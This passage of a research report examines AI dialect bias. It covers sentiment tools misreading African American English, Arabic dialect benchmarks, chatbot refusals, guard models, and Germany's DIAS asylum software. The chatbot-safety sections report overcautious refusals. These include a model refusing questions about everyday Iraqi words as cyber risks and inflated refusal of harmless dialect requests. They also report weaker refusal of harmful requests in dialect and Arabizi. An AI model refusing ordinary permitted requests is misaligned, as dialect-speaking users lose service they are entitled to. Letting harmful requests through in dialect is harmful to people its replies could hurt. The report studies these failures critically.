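Some of this difference comes from the rewriting. GPT-4o-mini replaced "such a bitch" with "so difficult" in one tweet and removed the word "ass" from another, so the standard English versions were also milder. The study had no control in which tweets were reworded without changing dialect, so it is unclear how many labels would change from rewording alone. One tweet thanked God for another morning and then complained about annoying people. Claude 3 Haiku labeled it negative in AAE and positive in standard English, and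 either label is defensible.

Hassan and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini turn the standard versions back into AAE. Llama labelled 742 of these new versions negative but the original AAE tweets neutral. Since both versions were in AAE, dialect alone cannot explain the change. GPT-4o-mini may write a harsher or exaggerated form of AAE.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by using 20 pairs of messages with the same content. The AAE version in each pair added documented features of the dialect, such as *ain't* and the habitual *be*. All 19 LLMs tested were more likely to label the AAE version as expressing anger, by 15 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them. The problem was not confined to small or old models, since the LLMs included GPT-5. However,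 the messages were constructed for the study and may not represent how people write.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, used real tweets from Los Angeles, 875 of which people labelled for emotion. For tweets with many features of African American English (AAE), the researchers used only labels from African American annotators who spoke the dialect. SpanEmo, a widely used encoder, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the AAE tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but its false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high, and it missed joy four times as often, on AAE tweets as on the others. A word list was among the least accurate tools on both kinds of tweet.

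Swearing explains part of the gap, because the labels from models and from annotators who did not speak AAE depended more on swear words and slurs than the labels from AAE-speaking annotators did. The exact rates are less certain because most AAE tweets had only two annotators, and the researchers counted an emotion as present at a score of just 0.05, which produces many false positives in any dialect. Resende found that sentiment and toxicity tools were more biased against AAE expressions in online text than in spoken interviews, so results from tweets may not apply to transcribed speech such as customer calls.

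### Results for Arabic and African languages

The evidence for Arabic dialects is more mixed. Alharbi, Ezzini and colleagues tuned three LLMs for sentiment analysis and tested them on the same hotel reviews in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), Saudi Arabic and Moroccan Arabic. The table gives macro-F1 with instructions in MSA.

| Model | MSA reviews | Saudi reviews | Moroccan reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
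| Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Only DeepSeek did clearly worse on the dialects. Each variety had about 108 test reviews, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The dialect reviews were machine-translated from Modern Standard Arabic and corrected by native speakers, so they may have kept some standard wording that a Moroccan guest would not use.

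The language of the instructions sometimes mattered more than the language of the review. With English instructions, Qwen2.5 scored below 0.30 on all three varieties, including MSA. Instructions in the dialect of the review helped DeepSeek but lowered macro-F1 for the other two models compared with instructions in MSA.

The competition described in *AHaSIS* (Alharbi, Chafik and colleagues, 2025) also used the Saudi and Moroccan reviews. Twelve teams had 860 labelled reviews for training and 216 for testing, and their systems classified 73% to 81% of the test reviews correctly. The winner combined three encoders, including one for Saudi and one for Moroccan Arabic. The best team to prompt an LLM reached 76% by giving GPT-4o similar labelled reviews with each test review, while another team got 69% from the same model.

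*Arabic-Centric Large Language Models for Dialectal Arabic Sentiment Analysis Task* (Alahmari, Atwell and colleagues, 2025) compared an encoder tuned on reviews and Saudi proverbs with three Arabic-centred LLMs that had no training for the task. On the same test set, the encoder scored 75% F1 and the LLMs scored 65% to 70%. This suggests that a few hundred labelled reviews are worth collecting. However, with 216 test reviews the margin of error is five or six points either way, and current LLMs are much stronger than those tested.

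Newer systems still do worse on dialects in some tasks other than sentiment analysis. In *Evaluating Jev on Arabic*, Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model designed to choose among fixed answers, on matching MSA and dialect texts. Its accuracy was 0.35 points lower on dialects when it sorted sentences by topic, but 7.9 points lower when it classified banking requests in Palestinian Arabic. None of the matched tests covered sentiment, but the team has planned one with Egyptian and Gulf tweets.

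The usual starting point for African languages is AfriSenti, a collection of more than 110,000 labelled tweets in 14 languages that Shamsuddeen Muhammad and colleagues released in 2023. It includes Hausa, Swahili and Amharic, as well as Algerian and Moroccan Arabic. In a competition that year, the best system for languages with training tweets had an average F1 score of about 71%. For Tigrinya and Oromo, which had no training tweets, the best average was about 58%. The two figures cover different languages, so labelled data may not explain the whole difference.

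### False differences between communities

Classification errors can make two communities look different when they are not. For example, if 30% of posts in both communities are negative but a tool is more accurate on community A's dialect than on community B's, it may report different shares of negative posts for the two.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are truly negative | 30% | 30% |
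| Negative posts that the tool detects | 90% | 70% |
| Other posts that it wrongly labels negative | 5% | 25% |
| Posts that it labels negative | 30.5% | 38.5% |

The last row comes from this formula:

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of negative posts, s is the share of those posts that the tool detects, f is its false positive rate, and m is the share of all posts it labels negative. For community B, m = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.385. Community B appears angrier by 8 percentage points, although the tool misses more of its negative posts.

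Errors can reverse a real difference. If only 20% of community B's posts were negative, the tool would report 34%, more than community A's 30.5%.

Analysts who know the error rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

This gives (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 30% for community A and (0.385 − 0.25) / 0.45 = 30% for community B. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

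The correction requires a labelled sample from each community, drawn from the kind of posts under study. It is less reliable where the tool is worse, because it then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. If an analyst estimated community B's false positive rate as 22% instead of 25%, the corrected share would be 34% instead of 30%. Disagreement among annotators also adds uncertainty. The correction applies only to the total, so a company cannot use it to identify which customers' posts the tool has misclassified.

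Comparing a community only with its own past avoids some of these problems if the error rates stay the same. But if the true share of negative posts rose by 10 percentage points, the measured share would rise by 8.5 points in community A and 4.5 in community B, so a company would be slower to notice growing dissatisfaction in B.

If nobody in either group of tweets were angry, SpanEmo would still label 25% of one group and 60% of the other as angry. Dorn and colleagues also ran emotion models on 2.7 million tweets and found that the models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (a correlation of 0.27). People in those neighbourhoods may have tweeted more angrily, but a researcher would have to correct for the models' errors before concluding this from the predictions.

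### Do the errors change decisions?

Customer-service departments can use sentiment scores to decide which messages to answer first, and websites could use them to rank posts or reviews. Companies use them to track opinion about their brands, and social scientists use them to study public opinion. The harm from a wrong score depends on the use. A false anger label might get a customer a faster reply, or it might lead staff to treat the customer as hostile. In opinion research, the harm is more likely to be representational, because a whole community appears angrier than it is.

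The evidence that the tools make these errors is much stronger than the evidence that the errors have changed anyone's decision. Hassan and colleagues warn of unfair results in customer feedback and social media monitoring but did not study a company that uses the tools for either purpose. Das and colleagues began their audit after an earlier study of the Bengali version of the question-and-answer site Quora. Users there thought that moderation favoured the other country's Bengalis, but the researchers could not determine whether sentiment tools had played any part. To settle such a question, researchers would need a company's scores and the decisions it based on them, and would then have to check which decisions would have been different with correct scores.

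## Chatbots and their safety filters when users write in dialect

A chatbot has more to do than a sentiment tool, which only has to choose a label. It must understand a request written in dialect, decide whether the request is safe to answer, and reply in language the user can easily read. A chatbot can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, and a single score can hide which one failed. For example, most tests of understanding count a refusal as a wrong answer, even if the chatbot understood the request.

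### Mizan's gap between MSA and Iraqi Arabic

Alseelawi and Aljumaily, who are on the Iraqi government's team building a national language model, tested 27 systems on Mizan, a benchmark with one track in MSA and one for Iraq. Every system scored lower on the Iraqi track, most by 14 to 18 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested three days after its release, scored 100 on the MSA track and 84.4 on the Iraqi one.

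The large gap between the MSA and Iraqi scores may not be due to dialect alone, because the two tracks use different questions. The MSA scores come from 20 comprehension questions and 20 knowledge questions. The Iraqi scores come from 50 questions about Iraqi words and sentences, 50 about Iraq's history, geography, institutions and popular culture, and 50 simulated official letters. A system can therefore lose points for giving the wrong number of Iraqi governorates, even if it handles the dialect perfectly.

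The most important task required systems to extract six details from each letter, such as the issuing authority, the date and the action required. Every system scored between 32 and 56. Some copied the whole letterhead instead of naming the issuing office, and some invented details that a letter didn't contain. These mistakes have more to do with Iraqi office conventions than with dialect, since officials normally write letters in formal Arabic. The Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) track has no such task.

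The Iraqi score is a plain average:

Iraqi track = (comprehension + knowledge + letters) / 3

GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 on the letters. If it had answered every other question correctly, its track score would be (100 + 100 + 53.7) / 3 = 84.6, almost exactly the published figure. Nearly all of its gap therefore comes from the letters.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily interpret the gap as a lack of dialect competence that larger models alone won't fix, but their own scores don't support this for the strongest systems. Weaker systems did have more trouble with the Iraqi questions. The small model Llama 3.1 averaged at most about 76 on comprehension and knowledge, compared with 80 on the Modern Standard Arabic track.

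Multiple-choice questions are also an easy test of comprehension, because picking the right meaning from four options is simpler than following a long, untidy message. Mizan includes 150 open-ended tasks that would test comprehension better, but human judges had not yet graded them.

### The same content in MSA and dialect

A fairer comparison gives a system the same content in both MSA and dialect. In November 2026, Elsafty and colleagues did this with four existing datasets that have both versions of each item. They compared Jev, the model that chooses among fixed answers; Gemma-4-31B, a general model from Google; and Jais 2, a smaller Arabic-centred model. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma and Jais 2.

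| Task | Gemma, MSA | Gemma, dialect | Jais 2, MSA | Jais 2, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sentences by topic | 88.8% | 88.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Answering knowledge questions | 79.0% | 75.5% | 53.2% | 49.4% |
| Classifying banking requests | 75.9% | 71.5% | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 73.2% |

The gap is close to zero for sorting sentences by topic, probably because a few familiar words are enough to identify a topic such as sport or travel. Reading comprehension depends on details, so a misread word is more likely to cause a wrong answer. Elsafty and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in wording and translation quality, so the task may not fully explain the difference.

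A model can also have a small gap and still be too inaccurate to be useful. Jais 2 lost slightly less accuracy than Gemma on the Palestinian Arabic banking requests, but it classified only about one in six correctly.

Averages across dialects understate the loss in some of them. In reading comprehension, Gemma's accuracy fell by 2.4 points in Egyptian, 6.3 in Moroccan and 8.1 in Mesopotamian, the group that includes Iraqi. The 8.1-point drop raised its error rate from 5.6% to 13.7%, so an Iraqi who relied on it would get about two and a half times as many wrong answers. Jev's largest loss, 8.56 points, was also in Mesopotamian.

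Gemma-4-31B has a gap of 17.6 points on Mizan, more than twice its gap on the matched test. But no system scored above 56.4 on Mizan's letters, so Gemma must have averaged at least 95 on the other Iraqi questions. Without the letters, Mizan gives no evidence that the dialect gap is larger than on the matched test.

Matched tests may understate the gap in ordinary messages, because the reading passages are translations, often about subjects that few people would discuss in dialect. The Sa'idi Egyptian study, which changed individual grammatical features, also found mostly small losses and has a similar limitation.

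#### Dialogues from 13 countries

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (May 2026) uses more everyday material. Its 3,471 short conversations cover subjects such as weddings, food and parenting, and each appears in both MSA and the dialect of one of 13 countries. The model has to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options.

GPT-5 chose correctly in 94.3% of the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) dialogues and 94.8% of the dialect ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was also about equally accurate on both. Smaller open models lost more accuracy on the dialect dialogues. SILMA-9B, an Arabic-centred model, fell from 78.3% to 71.6%. Because an OpenAI model drafted the dialogues in MSA before native speakers revised and translated them, they may have been easier for GPT-5.

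These tests suggest that the strongest chatbots understand everyday dialect nearly as well as MSA when they only have to choose an answer. Open questions about less common expressions are harder, as Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues' test of Saudi Arabic showed.

### Do Arabic-specialised models do better?

On Mizan's Iraqi track, two models built for Arabic scored lower than a general model of similar size. SILMA-9B scored 63.2 and ALLaM-7B, which the Saudi data and AI authority developed, scored 64.7, while Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, scored 73.9. Alseelawi and Aljumaily conclude that specialising in Arabic currently means specialising in Modern Standard Arabic.

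Their figures don't show this. They write that the two Arabic models matched Ministral on MSA, but their table gives both Arabic models 80 and Ministral 90. All three have gaps of about 15 to 17 points between tracks, so the Arabic models were weaker overall, not especially in dialect. The researchers also ran the two Arabic models in a compressed form, which can reduce accuracy. Llama 3.1, a general model of similar size, scored lower than both on the Iraqi track.

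The 13-country dialogues gave the opposite result. Two Arabic-centred models, Hala-9B and SILMA-9B, chose the right reply in 73% and 72% of the dialect conversations, compared with 61% for Gemma 2, the best general model of similar size. ALLaM-7B got 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The scoring used the probability each model gave each option, which can make a model look worse than it would if it wrote its answer.

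The age of the general models may explain much of the disagreement. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and general models have improved since. Elsafty and colleagues tested models on 43 tasks, most of them in Arabic. On average, the Arabic-centred Jais 2 and ALLaM-7B scored about 54 out of 100, while the general models Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B scored 59 and 67. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Arabic-centred Fanar-2-27B scored 54 and the equally large Qwen3.5-27B scored 66. A company that buys a model because it is labelled "Arabic" may therefore serve its dialect-speaking customers worse than it would with a recent general model.

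Specialising in Arabic may still help models write in dialect. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* tested whether models could continue a conversation in a particular dialect. According to an automatic identifier, the Arabic-focused ALLaM-7B used the correct dialect 36% of the time, compared with 16% for Gemma 2.

### Replying in dialect

In the same test, even leading chatbots had more trouble writing dialect than understanding it. The identifier classified 45% of GPT-5's responses and 50% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as being in the requested country's dialect. North African dialects and Emirati Arabic were especially difficult for the models, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi Researchers Build AI Benchmark Across 13 Arabic Dialects*.

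These percentages are probably too low. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for MSA, which it writes well, the identifier recognised only 72% of the replies as MSA. The identifier also had to assign each reply to a single country's variety, although many short replies would fit several.

The researchers' other measure is probably too generous. They used GPT-5 to grade every model's output, including its own. In a separate translation task, GPT-5 gave its own dialect translations an average of 4.5 out of 5 and those by native speakers 3.9. This gap seems more likely to come from a bias toward its own style than from better translations. Native speakers who didn't know where each text came from would grade the texts more reliably.

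Some smaller models wrote almost no dialect. On ALDi, a scale of how dialectal a text is, native speakers' translations averaged 0.61, while Hala-9B's averaged 0.06. Hala-9B's output was almost pure Modern Standard Arabic, even though it had done well at choosing replies to conversations in dialect.

#### Replies when nobody specifies the variety

Most people write to a chatbot in their own variety without telling it which one to use. Abdelnasser and colleagues sent their SalamahBench requests to three Arabic-centred models, ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1. Two people identified the variety of 1,440 sampled replies, and a third settled disagreements. Only 22 replies were in a dialect: 15 in Moroccan, four in Egyptian, two in Lebanese and one in Syrian.

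A sixth of the sampled requests (240) were in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), where a reply in MSA is expected. Of the 1,200 dialect requests, at most 22 (1.8%) received a reply in any dialect. ALLaM 2 wrote 13 of the 15 replies in Moroccan Arabic, so the other two models wrote almost everything in MSA.

Every request in SalamahBench is harmful, and a model may have learned a stock refusal in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), so its replies to ordinary questions might be more varied. But chatbots can also answer ordinary requests in MSA when the user writes in dialect. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) describes a test of a larger ALLaM model in HUMAIN Chat, a Saudi chatbot. When a tester asked in Hijazi Arabic for the news from Jeddah, the chatbot understood the request and wrote a long bulletin in MSA.

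Developers can train a chatbot to reply in dialect. *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) reports that a version of ALLaM wrote 84.2% of its test replies in Saudi dialect and 6.2% in MSA after extra training on Saudi Arabic, in which each instruction included a label naming the dialect. Those figures come from another automatic classifier, and such tools can confuse Gulf Arabic with MSA.

Whether a chatbot should reply in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) or in dialect by default depends on the user and the task. MSA is natural in a news bulletin, and many users may find a machine's imitation of their dialect irritating. But MSA would sound odd in a joke or a conversation about a family quarrel, and people with little schooling may find it hard to read. These models seem to use MSA for nearly everything.

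### Refusing harmless and harmful requests

A chatbot's safety training and filters should stop it from helping with harmful requests without blocking harmless ones. Two rates are needed to measure this:

benign refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

harmful refusal rate = harmful requests refused / all harmful requests

If a refusal counts as flagging a request as harmful, the benign refusal rate is the false positive rate, and a high rate means *over-refusal*. A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score if only the harmful refusal rate were reported.

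In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five small models only on examples of refusals. Within ten training steps, one of them, ALLaM-7B, was refusing every harmful request in the main test and 99.9% of the harmless ones. When they added examples of helpful answers to the training data, selected versions of the five models refused about 90% to 93% of harmful requests and 14% to 23% of harmless ones.

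Making a chatbot more cautious can lead it to refuse many more harmless requests. Among the versions of ALLaM that refused at least 90% of harmful requests, the lowest refusal rate for harmless requests was 16.5%. Among those that refused at least 95%, it was 39.9%. Setting this threshold means deciding how many harmless questions it is worth refusing to prevent one more harmful answer, and tests in Modern Standard Arabic won't show how that choice affects dialect speakers.

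Zbib and colleagues therefore rewrote a smaller set of requests in Egyptian Arabic, Levantine Arabic and Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals). Many of the harmless requests in this set concern sensitive subjects, such as medicine or law. The table shows how often the chatbots refused harmless requests before any extra training.

| Model | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
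| ALLaM-7B | 10.8% | 31.3% | 17.1% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Fanar-9B | 5.8% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 3.3% |

ALLaM refused almost three times as many harmless requests in Egyptian Arabic as in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), although it is an Arabic-centred model and Egyptian is among the best-resourced dialects. The refusal rate of Fanar, which is also Arabic-centred, hardly changed. With 520 harmless requests in each variety, ALLaM's difference is too large to be due to chance, but chance can explain most of Fanar's.

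The refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 5 to 15 percentage points in Egyptian for every model except ALLaM, and it fell further in Arabizi. Some models thus became both less helpful and less protective when users wrote in a different form. Extra training with refusals in MSA raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in Arabizi in all five models, but none reached 90%, and ALLaM and Llama still refused more than 40% of harmless requests.

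A chatbot can fail to refuse a harmful request without helping with it. Human reviewers examined 44 replies to harmful requests that the model hadn't effectively refused. They judged that 25 were harmful, nine were partial refusals, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe. Confused replies are a particular problem in languages that a model handles badly, where it can look safe merely because it didn't understand the request. *AfriGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, counts confused replies as unsafe handling, along with unjustified refusals of harmless requests.

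The exact rates warrant some caution because all five models are small and no longer current, and the dialect requests are rewritten versions of other requests. The Egyptian results are more reliable than the Arabizi ones. Reviewers found 27 of 30 sampled Egyptian requests natural or mostly natural, compared with 22 of 30 in Arabizi. An automatic judge identified refusals with 77.5% accuracy on Arabizi and at least 87.5% on the other forms.

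### Everyday Iraqi words classed as a cyber risk

In Mizan, a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had a perfect MSA score but scored only 77.3 on the Iraqi track, well below two other Claude models. Alseelawi and Aljumaily examined its answers and found that some were blank. The model had refused six of the 50 Iraqi comprehension questions (12%) and one other Iraqi item.

The refused questions asked about words such as *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good"), *jahhal* ("children") and *chaykhana* ("tea house"). Anthropic's system gave "cyber", a category for content about attacks on computers, as the reason for each refusal. Fable 5 refused the same seven questions in three separate runs, both through an intermediary service and directly through Anthropic. The other 26 systems, including the two Claude models without Fable 5's additional safety measures, refused none.

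Fable 5 refused six of the Iraqi Arabic comprehension questions but answered nearly all the others correctly. If it had also answered those six, its track score would have been about 81, close to Claude Opus 5's 82. An ordinary score would have made the refusals look like poor Iraqi Arabic, but they apparently came from the safety measures and not from gaps in the model's knowledge of the dialect.

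Alseelawi and Aljumaily suggest that a filter trained on little dialect treats everyday words as suspicious. That is plausible, but the filter let 44 other Iraqi comprehension questions through, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. They also attribute the refusals to dialect because Fable 5 refused nothing on the MSA track. But that track had only 20 comprehension questions, and a filter that refused 12% of questions in any variety would have about an 8% chance of refusing none of them. Asking Fable 5 for the meanings of 50 comparable MSA words would be an easy way to settle this.

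The 12% is also an uncertain estimate of how often Iraqis would meet this problem. With 50 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 24%. In addition, few people ask a chatbot to define *hassa*. They use the word in requests about other things, and the study doesn't show whether a chatbot would refuse those too.

### Guard models

Developers use guard models as filters for chatbots, and researchers use them to grade replies when there are tens of thousands, too many to read by hand. If a guard model handles Arabic badly, it can both let harmful replies through and make an unsafe chatbot look safe.

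Abdelnasser and colleagues compared the outputs of three guard models with human labels for their 1,440 sampled replies. People judged 610 of these replies unsafe. The last column of the table is calculated from their published counts.

| Guard model | Accuracy | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 4% |
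| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 3% |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3% |

PolyGuard was hardly more accurate than a program that called every reply safe, which would have been right 57.6% of the time. Qwen3Guard caught far more unsafe replies, but it also flagged nearly a fifth of the safe ones. Combining the three guards did worse than using Qwen3Guard alone, because the two weaker guards could outvote it. The researchers chose a sample with many flagged replies, so the error rates in ordinary conversations would be different.

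Because 98.5% of the replies were in MSA, the table provides almost no evidence of how these guards classify replies in dialect. This gap will matter more if developers train chatbots to reply in dialect, since the guards would then have to check text on which hardly anyone has tested them. Their accuracy may vary by dialect, since the best classifier of users' requests in ArabicDialectSafety did worst on Moroccan.

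#### Harmful replies by dialect

Abdelnasser and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as a judge to compare how often each model gave a harmful or questionable reply to the same request in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and in five regional varieties. They averaged the rates over 11 kinds of harm so that rare kinds counted as much as common ones.

Karnak 1's rate rose from 21.5% in MSA to an average of 25.4% in the dialects, and Fanar 2's rose from 11.4% to 12.9%. ALLaM 2's fell from 7.4% to 6.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The general model Qwen 3.8 27B had the lowest rate in MSA, at 1.3%, but its rate rose to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. Much of that increase came from requests that would infringe copyright. Dialect weakened the safety behaviour of three of the four models, but the rates differed more between models than between MSA and dialect.

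ALLaM 2 looks safest among the three Arabic-centred models, but it also refused the most requests, about 80% by Qwen3Guard's count. SalamahBench contains no harmless requests, so its results can't show whether a model has good judgement or is too cautious. Zbib and colleagues found that an ALLaM model of the same size refused 31% of harmless Egyptian requests, so excessive caution may partly explain ALLaM 2's result.

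### Harms to users

When a chatbot misunderstands a request, the harm is mainly allocative. If someone who asks about a medicine in Iraqi Arabic is more likely to get a wrong answer than another user who asks the same question, they receive a worse service. Over-refusal withholds the service altogether. If the chatbot cites a cyber risk as its reason for refusing, the harm is also representational, because it has misdescribed ordinary Iraqi speech as a sign of hacking.

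When a chatbot answers dialect in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the harm is mainly representational and arises only in some settings. A chatbot that understands Moroccan Arabic but never writes it implies that the dialect needs correcting. For users who struggle to read formal Arabic, replies in MSA are also an allocative harm. A chatbot that fails to refuse harmful requests in dialect protects dialect users, and anyone its replies might hurt, less than it does in MSA.

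None of these studies observed people using a chatbot for their own purposes, so their results can't show how often Arabic speakers write to chatbots in dialect, or whether they notice when a fluent answer is based on a misreading of their message. A person whose request is refused might rephrase it in MSA or English, which takes a few seconds, or might give up. The benchmarks don't measure which is more common, or how this varies between users. Researchers could find out by giving people with different levels of education the same practical task, such as working out how to renew an identity card, and recording who completes it in dialect, who switches to MSA or English, and who gives up.

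## Decisions about people based on dialect or machine translation

When an official or employer uses software to assess people's speech or writing, a mistake can lead to them losing their freedom, their right to stay in a country or a job. These losses are allocative harms. People can rephrase a question that a chatbot misreads, but they can't easily correct a mistake in one of these assessments because they may never learn what the software got wrong. The best-documented system that could cause such harms is one that Germany's asylum office uses on Arabic speakers.

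### The German asylum office's dialect software

The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) introduced the software, DIAS, in 2017. According to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, the office was under pressure after many asylum seekers arrived in 2015 and 2016 and a German far-right extremist known as Franco A. obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. The office uses DIAS mainly on applicants aged 14 or over who have no passport or whose papers look forged.

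Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes the procedure. A staff member dials an internal number, and the applicant spends two or three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical models of five Arabic dialect groups (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) and of Dari and Farsi. It then returns probabilities, such as 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. The software can use pronunciation, unlike tools that identify dialects in text.

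The result goes into the applicant's file before the main interview. If it doesn't fit the claimed origin, the caseworker is supposed to ask more specific questions. A result of 85% Gulf means that the recording resembles the Gulf model much more than the others, not that the speaker has an 85% chance of being a Gulf citizen. A Syrian who grew up in Kuwait could get the same result.

#### Official recognition rates

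BAMF maintains that DIAS has no "error rate", because its results are only indications of origin. The office does have a *recognition rate*, the share of test recordings for which the software correctly identifies the dialect. The federal government (Bundesregierung) has reported this rate to parliament several times, first in *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2018).

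| Date of statement | Recognition rate for Arabic dialects |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | About 85%, and over 90% for Levantine |
| August 2022 | About 80% from 2017 to 2020, then about 85% |
| November 2023 | About 87% |
| June 2026 | Up to 85%, as Verfassungsblog reports BAMF's position |

The first two statements contradict each other about 2018. The test set was several hundred recordings checked by language experts. If it had 500, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the rise from 85% to 87% could be due to chance. In 2022 members of parliament asked for a separate rate for each language and dialect. The government gave about 73% for the Dari and Farsi models and 78% for Pashto, but only one figure for all the Arabic dialects.

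#### What the rate means for 1,000 applicants

At a recognition rate of 87%, the software gets the dialect wrong for 130 of every 1,000 applicants. To see what this means for a caseworker, suppose that 100 of the 1,000, an invented figure, lie about where they come from. Suppose also that the result conflicts with an applicant's account whenever the software is wrong about a truthful applicant or right about a lying one.

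| | True account | False account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Result conflicts with account | 117 | 87 | 204 |
| Result supports account | 783 | 13 | 796 |

Of the 204 applicants whose results conflict with their accounts, 117 (57%) are telling the truth, so a caseworker who treated a conflicting result as proof of lying would be wrong more often than right. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants had lied, about 88% of the conflicting results would concern honest people. A conflicting result is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance that an account is false from 10% to 43%, while a supporting result lowers that chance to under 2%.

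The total of 204 is close to the real figures. *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2023) reports that 22% of results in 2022 and 19% in the first half of 2023 did not support the applicant's account. These figures don't prove that a tenth of applicants lie, because the recognition rate measured in a test may not hold for a nervous person on an office phone.

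Riemer, Rau and Schalast (2026), in *Registration of the asylum application*, report that only 9% of results in the first half of 2024 did not support the applicant's account, and describe this as better accuracy. But the share would also fall if fewer people lied, or if the office tested a different group, and it used DIAS only 2,431 times in those months, compared with 22,947 a year earlier. Even if everyone had been honest, the 13% error rate from the software's tests should have produced more than 9% conflicting results, so either the software did better than in its tests, or some of its mistakes didn't conflict with what applicants had said.

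#### Differences between nationalities

The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, from August 2022, includes a table of the share of results that did not support the applicant, broken down by nationality.

| Nationality on file | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algerian | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Iraqi | 11.6% | 15.1% |
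| Syrian | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Sudanese | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemeni | 8.7% | 72.2% |

Few people have a reason to pretend to be Moroccan or Algerian, since Germany rejects most asylum claims from both countries. The low figures for these two nationalities suggest that DIAS results rarely contradict honest Maghrebi speakers. Syrians were much more likely to receive protection, so more people may have falsely claimed to be Syrian. Results may also contradict some honest Syrians, because people in eastern Syria speak dialects close to Iraqi.

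The amount of training data doesn't explain this pattern. The software had 6,680 training recordings for Levantine, the dialect group of most Syrians, and only 1,823 for Maghrebi.

The Yemeni and Sudanese figures are the most worrying. None of the five models is specifically for Sudanese Arabic, and Yemen has several dialects that differ from those of the Gulf cities. The government gave no case numbers, and the 2022 percentages could come from as few as 18 Yemeni and 17 Sudanese results. Even so, neither chance nor a sudden drop in honesty is likely to explain the jump from 8.7% to 72.2% for Yemenis. A change in the software after its retraining in 2021, or in how staff recorded results, seems more likely.

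#### How much weight the result carries

BAMF defends the software by saying that people make the decisions. Its guidelines forbid caseworkers to grant or refuse protection on the basis of DIAS alone, and applicants can respond to a conflicting result at the interview. If serious doubts remain, the office can commission a language expert to analyse a separate recording of about 30 minutes, according to BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022). The software also helps honest applicants without papers, most of whom get a result that supports them.

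However, the government also said in 2018 that dialect is often the only clue to an applicant's origin apart from their own statements. A caseworker with just those two pieces of evidence may find it hard to give the software's result little weight. The government valued DIAS partly because it made many of the more expensive expert analyses unnecessary, so fewer applicants get the more thorough check.

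Critics also doubt that the office uses the software properly. Opposition members of parliament obtained a result based on 25.7 seconds of speech, although the office's instructions required two minutes. In *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2018), the government replied that it had not seen that result but acknowledged that short recordings and few training samples cause errors. Operators learned to use DIAS and three other tools in about four hours. Verfassungsblog reports that caseworkers still receive no proper training in the software's technical limits.

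A more basic objection is that dialects don't stop at national borders, and people's speech changes when they live abroad. The government replied in 2018 that changes in language ability don't matter because the software concentrates on pronunciation, but people's accents change too. Mark Liberman, who directs the American consortium that supplied most of the training data, told AlgorithmWatch that he was sceptical about classifying spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto by machine (*The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*). BAMF stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

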